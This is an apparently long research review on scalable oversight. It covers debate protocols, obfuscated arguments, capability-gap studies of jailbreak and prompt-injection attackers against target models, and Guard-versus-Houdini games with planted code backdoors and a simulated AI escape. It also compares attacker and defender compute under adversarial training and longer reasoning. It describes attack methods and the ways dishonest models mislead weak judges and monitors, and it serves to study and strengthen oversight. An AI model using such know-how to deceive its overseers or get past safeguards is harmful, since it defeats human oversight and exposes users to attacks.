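In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed overseeing stronger models through *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. In their theoretical analysis, they assumed that both debaters had unlimited compute, so they didn't show that an honest debater with a realistic amount of compute could win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit everyone except the liar. Take a computation of T steps that sometimes asks for human judgement:

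| Party | What it may spend |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | about T log T steps |
| Dishonest debater | unlimited |
| Judge | time proportional to log T and to the length of one question |
| Human judgements | a fixed number, however large T is |

In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step of the computation. Debater B goes through the steps and names one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people's judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins.

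*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little. For a circuit with 2²⁰ logic gates, about a million, 23 bits are enough. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate B objects to, and three more for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. However, this version again assumes all-powerful debaters.

Real human judgement varies from person to person. In an example from the 2023 paper, a model reviews studies on caffeine and learning, drops one as flawed, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If B objects, the judge asks human raters and checks whether the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the final answer. It doesn't grow with T, but the constant is very large.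 With K = 1, the protocol as printed has the judge collect about 20 million ratings of a single step. Presumably nobody tried to make that number small, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

Debate reduces the amount of human judgement that oversight needs, but not the amount of compute. Debater B has to be able to redo debater A's work, so the overseeing side as a whole uses about as much compute as the model it oversees. A budget for an oversight test should therefore count B's compute as part of the overseer's.

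### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate works only if A can write out an argument that people could in principle check from start to finish. It would take less work to let A summarise and let B pick the parts that need more detail. But *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This became known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

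The standard example is a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know this. A says it is prime anyway, splits the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and every known way to do that takes far more compute than A needs to make the claims. If B guesses, A splits the chosen part into ten again. If there is one factor to find, six rounds take A only 60 claims, and B has a one in a million chance of guessing right every time.

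In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have B give a probability for each claim instead of finding the false one. A then picks a claim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until a human judges the last one. At the start, A wins a small reward with the probability that B gives to A's overall answer. After that, A can earn more only by exposing errors in B's probabilities. If one claim in ten is false and neither side can tell which, B gives each a 10% chance of being false. A will most likely pick a true one, where B is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round of the same obfuscation, B is off by one point, so A earns almost nothing for it.

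The guarantees are weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. An honest A can win, whatever B does, if A can answer all the sub-claims and the argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. Against a dishonest A, there is always a B who does well on average over many questions, but B's strategy has to fit that particular A. True arguments that aren't stable lose. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

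The paper describes B's effort as comparable to A's, but only in the complexity theorist's sense of the word. B may need to run A's algorithm many times, and the bound on the number of runs grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is 1,536 for three sub-claims and about 10.7 billion for ten, and the bound has other factors as well. B might need far fewer runs in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that B's effort will be close to A's.

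### Claims that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that makes B's job much easier. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and A asserts that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing which papers are bad, B can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding one that A is wrong about.

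If A says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper would make that statement false, and a random pick finds that paper only one time in 50. The protocol therefore lets B object that an argument is too sensitive, and A then loses at once. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If each paper's correctness depends on further evidence, and so on for d levels, B catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run.

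With three levels and ρ = 4, each run has a one in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 290 runs catch one with 99% probability. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or about 970,000. With ρ = 50, reaching 99% would take around 576,000 runs, which saves little compared with checking everything.

Honesty is now the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Any protocol that gives the right answer at least 90% of the time then needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ judgements, or 52 in the example. This is probably the most useful formula in the theoretical literature for setting an overseer's budget, because it depends on the structure of the argument and not on the model's compute.

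Debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. They show that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, is enough if the result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. If the result would hold despite errors in 1% of the judgements, the verifier needs hundreds of judgements, even if the computation used millions.

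This requires extra work from the prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a small prototype in which checking took less work than redoing the computation for the largest circuits, but the prover did about 60 times the work of the plain computation. The paper also acknowledges that in its test cases, which took a majority over many views of an image, the verifier could have estimated the answer without a prover by sampling about as many views.

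### What decides which results apply

The main difference between filters and proofs is who has to do the convincing. A filter must accept ordinary prompts as they come, so an attacker can disguise a harmful prompt as an ordinary one, whereas a verifier can reject any claim that lacks evidence in the required form. If Ball and colleagues' model had to write out everything it did between reading a prompt and answering, a second model would be very unlikely to miss a trillion squarings. But the record would have to match what the model actually computed, and a language model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to do so.

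The positive results also apply only to questions that somebody can settle. Each debate ends with a step that a person can judge, and Freivalds' check ends by comparing two lists of numbers. Protocols of this kind don't help when nobody could recognise an output's harm, even after breaking the argument into small pieces.

The protocols that need the least compute also require claims that don't depend on a single detail. In the backdoor game of Engels and colleagues, a single hidden flaw lets Houdini win. The claim that a program is safe because each of its 10,000 lines is safe has ρ = 10,000, so random spot checks are no better than reading the whole program. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle such a claim if people could check the full argument for it, but then the Guard needs a helper with roughly as much compute as Houdini.

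## What happens when the tester is less capable than the system it tests?

The theorems about debate count the steps each side computes, but a language model can have plenty of compute and still be too weak to find an attack or spot a flaw. Experimenters therefore also measure the *capability gap*, the difference in general ability between the tester and the target on a stated scale. Most of the evidence comes from repeating the same test with stronger and weaker models in each role.

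### Six hundred pairs of attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open models as attackers, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Their 29 targets included closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with safety training usually refuse to help with an attack, so they first removed that training from the attackers by fine-tuning them, mostly on about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. Removing the safety training changed an attacker's exam score by at most four percentage points.

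The attackers tried to make the targets comply with 50 harmful requests, using up to four methods with nearly equal budgets:

| Method | Arrangement | Attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5 separate runs of 5 rounds | 25 |
| TAP | 7 prompts, then 3 rounds of 6 | 25 |
| PAP | 25 persuasion strategies drawn from a list of 40 | 25 |
| Crescendo | 3 conversations of 8 turns | 24 |

A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and each pair's score was the success rate of its best method.

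Even with equal numbers of attempts, the largest attacker used 144 times as many FLOPs per token as the smallest. To save money, the researchers also left out PAP and Crescendo when testing the closed targets, and ran TAP against them with only the strongest attackers. Those two omitted methods did better than the others against the more robust targets, so the measured success rates against closed models may be too low.

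Averaged over the targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a single target, Panfilov and colleagues found an S-shaped curve. They first convert the exam scores to logits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Logits stretch the ends of the scale. Going from 20% to 30% on the exam is a step of 0.54, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.5, because it removes ten elevenths of the remaining errors. For each target, the researchers then fit a line:

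logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

The slope k measures how strongly success depends on the gap, and it ranges from 0.9 to 2.3. The constant b measures how easy the target is to break when both models have the same score.

The strongest attacker in the study scored 62%. Suppose k = 1.5 and an attacker with that score succeeds on half of the requests against a target with the same score. Against an equally well-protected target that scores 82%, the gap is −1, so the odds of success fall by a factor of about 4.5 (e^1.5) and the success rate drops to 18%. Against a target that scores 92%, it drops to 5%.

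But protection varies widely between models. When the tester and its target have equal exam scores, the fitted lines predict a success rate of under 2% against Llama 2 7B and about 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training, and the researchers treated them as outliers.

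The curve also fits worst against strong targets, where a weak tester would need it most. It explains 60 to 80% of the variation in success rates against most of the open models, but only about 30% against o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gap in exam scores between the open and closed models may be an artefact, since the open models took the exam without step-by-step reasoning and the closed models' scores came from other sources.

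PAIR uses a scorer during the attack to give the attacker feedback, and many researchers use an expensive model for this. Panfilov and colleagues varied the quality of the scorer while keeping the attacker the same. Better scorers were better at picking out the most promising prompt, but the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. A red team that checks every attempt afterwards can therefore use a cheaper scorer and spend more on the attacker.

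### What this predicts for human red teams

Panfilov and colleagues extend the curve to people by treating a human red-teamer as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. They predict that as models pass that score, human red-teamers will succeed less often and eventually find little.

The direction of this forecast is more believable than its percentages. The forecast probably understates success, because the line behind it has b = −0.79, which is lower than in all but one of the 23 individual fits it's supposed to summarise. An exam score is also a strange stand-in for a person. In the experiment, an attacker started over with every request, whereas people remember what worked and reuse it.

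Some later evidence, mostly about *prompt injection*, points the same way. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, attacks people had written for a public competition, the GraySwan Arena, worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Those were old attacks replayed on new models, though, so people attacking the new models directly might do better.

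In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on scenarios from the same kind of competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without testing it first. It did clearly better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to attack other models, did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

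None of this shows that the capability gap is the cause, because developers have also been training their models against these attacks. After OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, for example, the human attacks from the competition failed completely.

### The same experiment with 2026 models

Kurakin and colleagues ran a smaller grid with much newer models and a larger budget. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, while the attacker tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool. The attacker was a group of 16 copies of one model that shared notes. Each copy got 20 calls to the target, for a total of 320. The targets ran without their outside filters.

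The table gives attack success rates within the first 150 target calls. The last column shows the strongest attacker with its full budget.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Argon, 320 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
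| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

A red team using any of the three Flash models would have reported no successful attacks on Argon in 150 calls per scenario. If it had used Argon as the attacker and a little over twice as many calls, it would have reported a 34% success rate.

However, the capability gap alone predicts very little here. Each Gemini model attacked itself once, so the gap was zero, yet the success rates were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. The weakest attacker succeeded in 91 of 100 scenarios against Kimi K3, a strong open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. So a target's general ability doesn't protect it unless its developer has also trained it to resist attacks.

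These numbers don't belong on Panfilov and colleagues' curve. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate that depends on the range of attacks and the definition of success, and that many published comparisons mix rates for which these differ. Talking a chatbot into a harmful answer is a different event from tricking an agent into a harmless but irrelevant tool call. Within each study, the goals and the definition of success stay fixed, so the comparisons between attackers are more reliable.

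### Ratings for overseers

Engels and colleagues measured the gap for oversight, where a Guard tries to catch a Houdini. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from past games. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins half its games when the two sides have equal ratings, about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower, and about 1% when it is rated 800 points lower.

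Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in every game. For its general ability, the researchers took its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then assumed a simple relationship between general ability and skill at a game:

- Below some level of ability, a model can't play at all, and its game rating is flat.
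- Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line.
- Once a model plays as well as anyone can, its rating is flat again.

They tested this by having models write programs to play a counting game with a known perfect strategy. The ratings were flat, then rose, then levelled off when the models found the strategy.

The slope of the middle part says how much an extra point of general ability is worth. If 100 more points of general ability add 50 points as a Guard but 150 as a Houdini, oversight gets harder with each generation of models, even if the overseer always comes from the same generation. The slopes turned out very different across the four games:

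| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of more general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret Mafia member among them | Both roles improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | A judge reads three rounds of argument and picks the true answer | Judges improve, debaters stay level |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a planted flaw | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster |
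| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company over five simulated months | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level |

The rules explain much of the difference. In Debate, the models on both sides count as Houdinis, so more skilled debaters make a better case for the truth as well as for the falsehood. In Backdoor Code, weak models often failed five times in a row to write a working backdoor that passed the program's tests, which counted as a win for the Guard. Stronger models succeeded more often, but Guards caught their working backdoors just as easily as those of weaker models. Houdini's steep slope in this game therefore comes from better programming and isn't evidence of better deception.

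Wargames depends heavily on its narrator, an instance of Gemini 2.0 Flash that determines what each side's plans achieve. A model that can describe a clever escape to a narrator may be unable to carry one out.

### Chains of overseers

If one overseer is too weak for the target, a chain of overseers might work. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

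Suppose the target is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to either role, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage when both players are equally able. If the first overseer oversees the target directly, the Guard is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each step. It wins each step with probability 76%, and all four with probability 0.76⁴, or about 33%. Adding more steps lowers the overall chance, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap makes success less likely. One direct step succeeds about 1% of the time, and two steps about 0.8%.

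Engels and colleagues put the measured slopes into this model and chose the best number of steps for each game. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, they got these success rates:

| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate shows hardly any successful oversight, because a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time. The rate is far higher than in the other three games, but a random player almost never wins those.

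All four figures are also extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the largest observable gap was 274 points. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue past that range, and that failing at one step doesn't make failing at the next more likely. Every model in the study is now well behind the frontier. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues admit that this is an imperfect measure of ability.

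The model doesn't include compute either. A chain of four steps needs four rounds of testing, each with a larger overseer that takes more compute to run than the last. The calculation doesn't determine whether this is better than using the same total compute for a single careful inspection.

### Weak judges of strong debaters

Engels and colleagues' debate game follows earlier experiments in which a weaker model judged stronger ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, coding and logic questions with nothing hidden from the judge. On these, debate didn't reliably beat asking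 the judge for the answer. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text.

Both papers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same comparison on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, which have checkable answers. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The study scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

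| Debater and judge | Share solved alone by debater, judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 74%, 65% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

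The size of the gap in solving ability doesn't determine the result. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles itself and still benefited a great deal. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% once a critic joined. Tests on five pairs of models make this rule plausible but don't establish it. A tester can still measure both conditions before relying on a weak judge.

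People may be better judges than weak models. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy didn't help them. Guessing would give 50%, and the judges started lower partly because the experimenters made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

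The two studies' results are consistent if debate mainly helps judges that can check claims themselves. A judge can run a counterexample through a program, but during a debate about supersonic airliners it can't look up whether they ever flew. Carro and colleagues also told each debater which side to take, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree when the solution looked right.

The best oversight format may depend on the size of the capability gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers, both more capable than the judge, work through their disagreement together instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% and hurt two stronger judges by about 3% each. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

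### Can more compute make up for less ability?

Data from Kurakin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many more calls a weaker attacker needs. In a second set of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash successfully attacked Argon in about 1% of scenarios within 150 calls, compared with 13% for Argon attacking itself. If every call had the same chance of working, 3.8 Flash would need about 2,300 calls per scenario to reach 13%, or 15 times as many. But this estimate rests on about one success, and a weak attacker might never succeed in some scenarios, however many calls it makes.

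OpenAI's tests suggest that extra compute can stop helping a weaker attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and counted successes as each attacker used more tokens. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Giving GPT-5.5 more tokens at that point would have made the test look more thorough without finding much more. The results also suggest using a cheap attacker model for easy goals and saving an expensive one for those that remain.

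Notes from earlier attacks can replace some ability. Kurakin and colleagues tried two attackers against Gemini 3.8 Flash, again with 150 calls per scenario:

| Attacker | No notes | Notes from attacks on an older model | Notes collected during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

With the old notes, the weaker attacker, 3.8 Flash, tripled its success rate without extra calls to the target, while Argon gained almost nothing. Both gained a lot when they could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers couldn't carry lessons over, so their curve may overstate the disadvantage of a weak red team that keeps good records. Even so, 3.8 Flash with its best notes still succeeded much less often than Argon did without notes.

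Compute can also make a tester more capable before the test, through training. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained it with about as much compute as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. The improvement might not show up on an exam like MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model trained to attack might not follow their curve, although the trained attackers they knew of in 2025 often did poorly against newer targets.

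For judges, *Hard2Verify* (2025) varies both ability and compute. Its task is to find the wrong steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the scores combine accuracy on right and wrong steps:

| Judge | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |

A model reasoning at high effort beat one with six times as many parameters reasoning at low effort by more than nine points, but the larger model won when both reasoned at length. Letting the smaller model think longer once worked better than taking many quick judgements from it. An overseer's budget should therefore state how the compute is divided as well as the total.

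Extra votes help only if each judge is more likely than not to judge the answer correctly. If a convincing wrong answer fools each judge 60% of the time, a majority of seven independent judges will accept it 71% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports this kind of failure among model judges that share blind spots. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from seven model judges instead of three. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), however, reports that combining the verdicts of many weak checkers kept improving accuracy as compute increased, with over 30 checker calls per question.

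More advice from the stronger side doesn't necessarily help a weak judge. Elasky and colleagues doubled the compute for consultancy on the programming problems by adding a second consultant, but consultancy still fell short of debate because neither consultant had the job of finding fault. A single critique gave the whole benefit of debate, and later rounds added nothing.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) compares spending on a stronger checker with spending on more answers from the model being checked. A fourth sampled answer added only 0.6 to 1.4 points of accuracy, while the stronger checker added around 5. Doubling the number of answers would probably not have matched that gain, but the paper didn't run that comparison.

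Except for the debates with assigned sides, all these studies of judges use unintentional mistakes. A target that is trying to get past its overseer can look for errors that the overseer misses. Even without such intent, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed set of checks more often, and it recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model producing the answers changes. An overseer's budget that was adequate for one target may therefore be too small for a stronger one, even on the same task.

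## Does extra compute help the attacker or the defender more?

Suppose a company doubles the compute it uses to protect a model. An attacker who wants to succeed as often as before will usually need more compute too, and the ratio between the two increases shows which side extra compute helps more. If the attacker also has to double, it helps both sides equally. If the attacker needs only 20% more, it helps the attacker more, and the company will have trouble staying ahead by adding compute.

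### Reading the rate off a plot

To measure the exchange rate, researchers first fix a success rate, such as 2%. They then find the attack compute A needed to reach it against versions of the target that received different amounts of defence compute D. They plot A against D with both axes logarithmic, so that every doubling covers the same distance. If the points lie near a straight line, then

A = c × D^β

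where β is the slope of the line and c sets its height. When the defender doubles D, the attacker has to multiply A by 2^β. A slope of 1 means parity. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. With a slope of 1.5, the attacker would need 1,000 times as much.

The number of queries an attack currently takes also matters. If it takes ten, and that number rises in proportion to the defender's compute, the defender still needs a thousand times as much compute to raise it to ten thousand.

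Defence compute also comes in two forms, training and longer reasoning. A company trains a model once, and that protects every later answer. Longer reasoning adds compute to each answer, including answers to honest users.

### Training a model against attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) drew this plot for *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. They turned ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Success is easy to define for a classifier, because an attack succeeds if the model labelled the text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They ran similar tests on Qwen2.5 models.

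The main attack was GCG, which tuned ten tokens at the end of each text. In each round of training, the researchers attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

To compare models of different sizes, the paper expresses compute as a share of *pretraining* compute, the amount used in a model's initial training on a huge body of text. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, those shares are roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for each attacked email and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the adversarial training. An attacker who attacked ten emails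 would therefore use about as much compute as the defender did.

The slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling both sides' compute favoured the attacker. But the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so attackers needed more compute for each unit of defence compute. Dividing both axes by pretraining compute doesn't affect this comparison, because it moves each line parallel to the parity line. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

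That forecast leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters took ten times the pretraining compute, and pretraining used far more compute than the defence did. Building a larger model only for safety would be a poor use of compute, but a company that is building one anyway gets the benefit without using extra pretraining compute.

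Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that larger models aren't consistently more robust.

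The defender's compute offsets less of the attacker's when the attacker does something new. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When GCG's tokens were moved from the very end of the text to near the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the tokens were moved to the beginning, no model kept much.

Extra compute may not be enough for a defender who trains against a weak attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses the Pythia data to estimate how much defence compute it takes to bring GCG's success rate down to 10%. Larger models needed less defence compute as a share of their pretraining compute. But when the training used only random strings of tokens, no model of any size reached 10%. A defender's total compute is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states which attacks the training used.

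### Letting the model think for longer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested the other form of defence on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason in writing before they answer. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, and recorded the attacker's success rate for each combination. They did no adversarial training for these tasks. Depending on the attack, the attacker's resources were the length of the prompt, the number of attempts, or the number of instructions planted in a web page. None of these is in FLOPs, so a slope of 1 on the paper's plots wouldn't mean parity in compute.

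In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried, for example, to make it answer 42. Stronger attacks worked more often, but any fixed attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. When the model answered questions from a web page with planted instructions, the attacks' success rate reached zero in most settings.

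Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules left it unclear what the model should refuse. An attacker model with up to 25 attempts rewrote forbidden requests, and it soon succeeded at every level of reasoning by the target. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, because many of the rewritten requests no longer broke the target's rules but the scorer still counted the answers as harmful.

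The attacker can also influence how much the model reasons. One prompt made o1-mini reason less than usual, which made it easier to attack. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning therefore improves protection on average, but not in every conversation.

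Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced:

| Reasoning level | Successful attacks from other levels that also worked here | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Attempts rose in proportion to reasoning compute only if the highest level used about twice as much compute as the lowest, and the real difference was probably larger. The averages are also based on only 20 successful prompts per level.

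### When longer reasoning hurts

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models, which they forced to reason for 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest length and 75% at the longest. It also got better at protecting a secret contained in its instructions, improving from about 60% to 80%. The models' responses to plainly harmful requests hardly changed.

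The QwQ result allows a rough estimate of the exchange rate between attacker and defender compute. The attacker's success rate fell from 65% to 25% as the model's reasoning budget grew 160-fold. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about four attempts at 25% would bring the attacker back to 65%. A 4-fold increase in attempts would then offset a 160-fold increase in reasoning, which is a slope of only about a quarter on a log-log scale. But the same planted instruction may fail every time, in which case repeating it wouldn't help, and extra reasoning would help the defender more than this estimate suggests.

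These results count only the final answer. If the attacker can read the reasoning too, a longer chain gives the model more chances to write down something it shouldn't. If each token carried an independent risk p of that, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens would be

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token had an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues measured a similar trend in a 14-billion-parameter model. When they scored only its reasoning, its resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer.

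How much harm an attacker can do through a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key that appears in the reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer says, but a model that repeats a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it has done no damage. Hiding the reasoning helps, although contestants in a public competition extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in under 8,000 attempts. Hiding it doesn't help if the model can use tools while it thinks. In a simulation of that setting, one model's resistance dropped from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

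### Training and reasoning together

How much a model gains from extra reasoning may depend on its earlier training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that read both images and text by repeatedly adjusting the pixels of a picture. They counted how many adjustments it took to make the model misdescribe an object. As a defence, they described the picture correctly in the prompt, repeating the description up to five times, and told the model to trust the text over the image.

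| Model | No defence | One description | Five descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 6.2 steps | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Heavy adversarial training | 25.4 steps | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The same addition to the prompt roughly doubled the attacker's work against the robust model but barely changed it against the other model. Most of the gain came from the first copy of the description, which practically gave the model the answer. The further gain from using five copies instead of one was small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, so the experiment is better evidence that information helps the defender than that extra compute does.

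A second experiment comes closer to testing compute. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model became significantly better at recognising attacked images when it reasoned for thousands of tokens, but only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the two defences build on each other. If so, the exchange rate for reasoning improves as a company does more adversarial training.

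### Published defences against attackers who adapt

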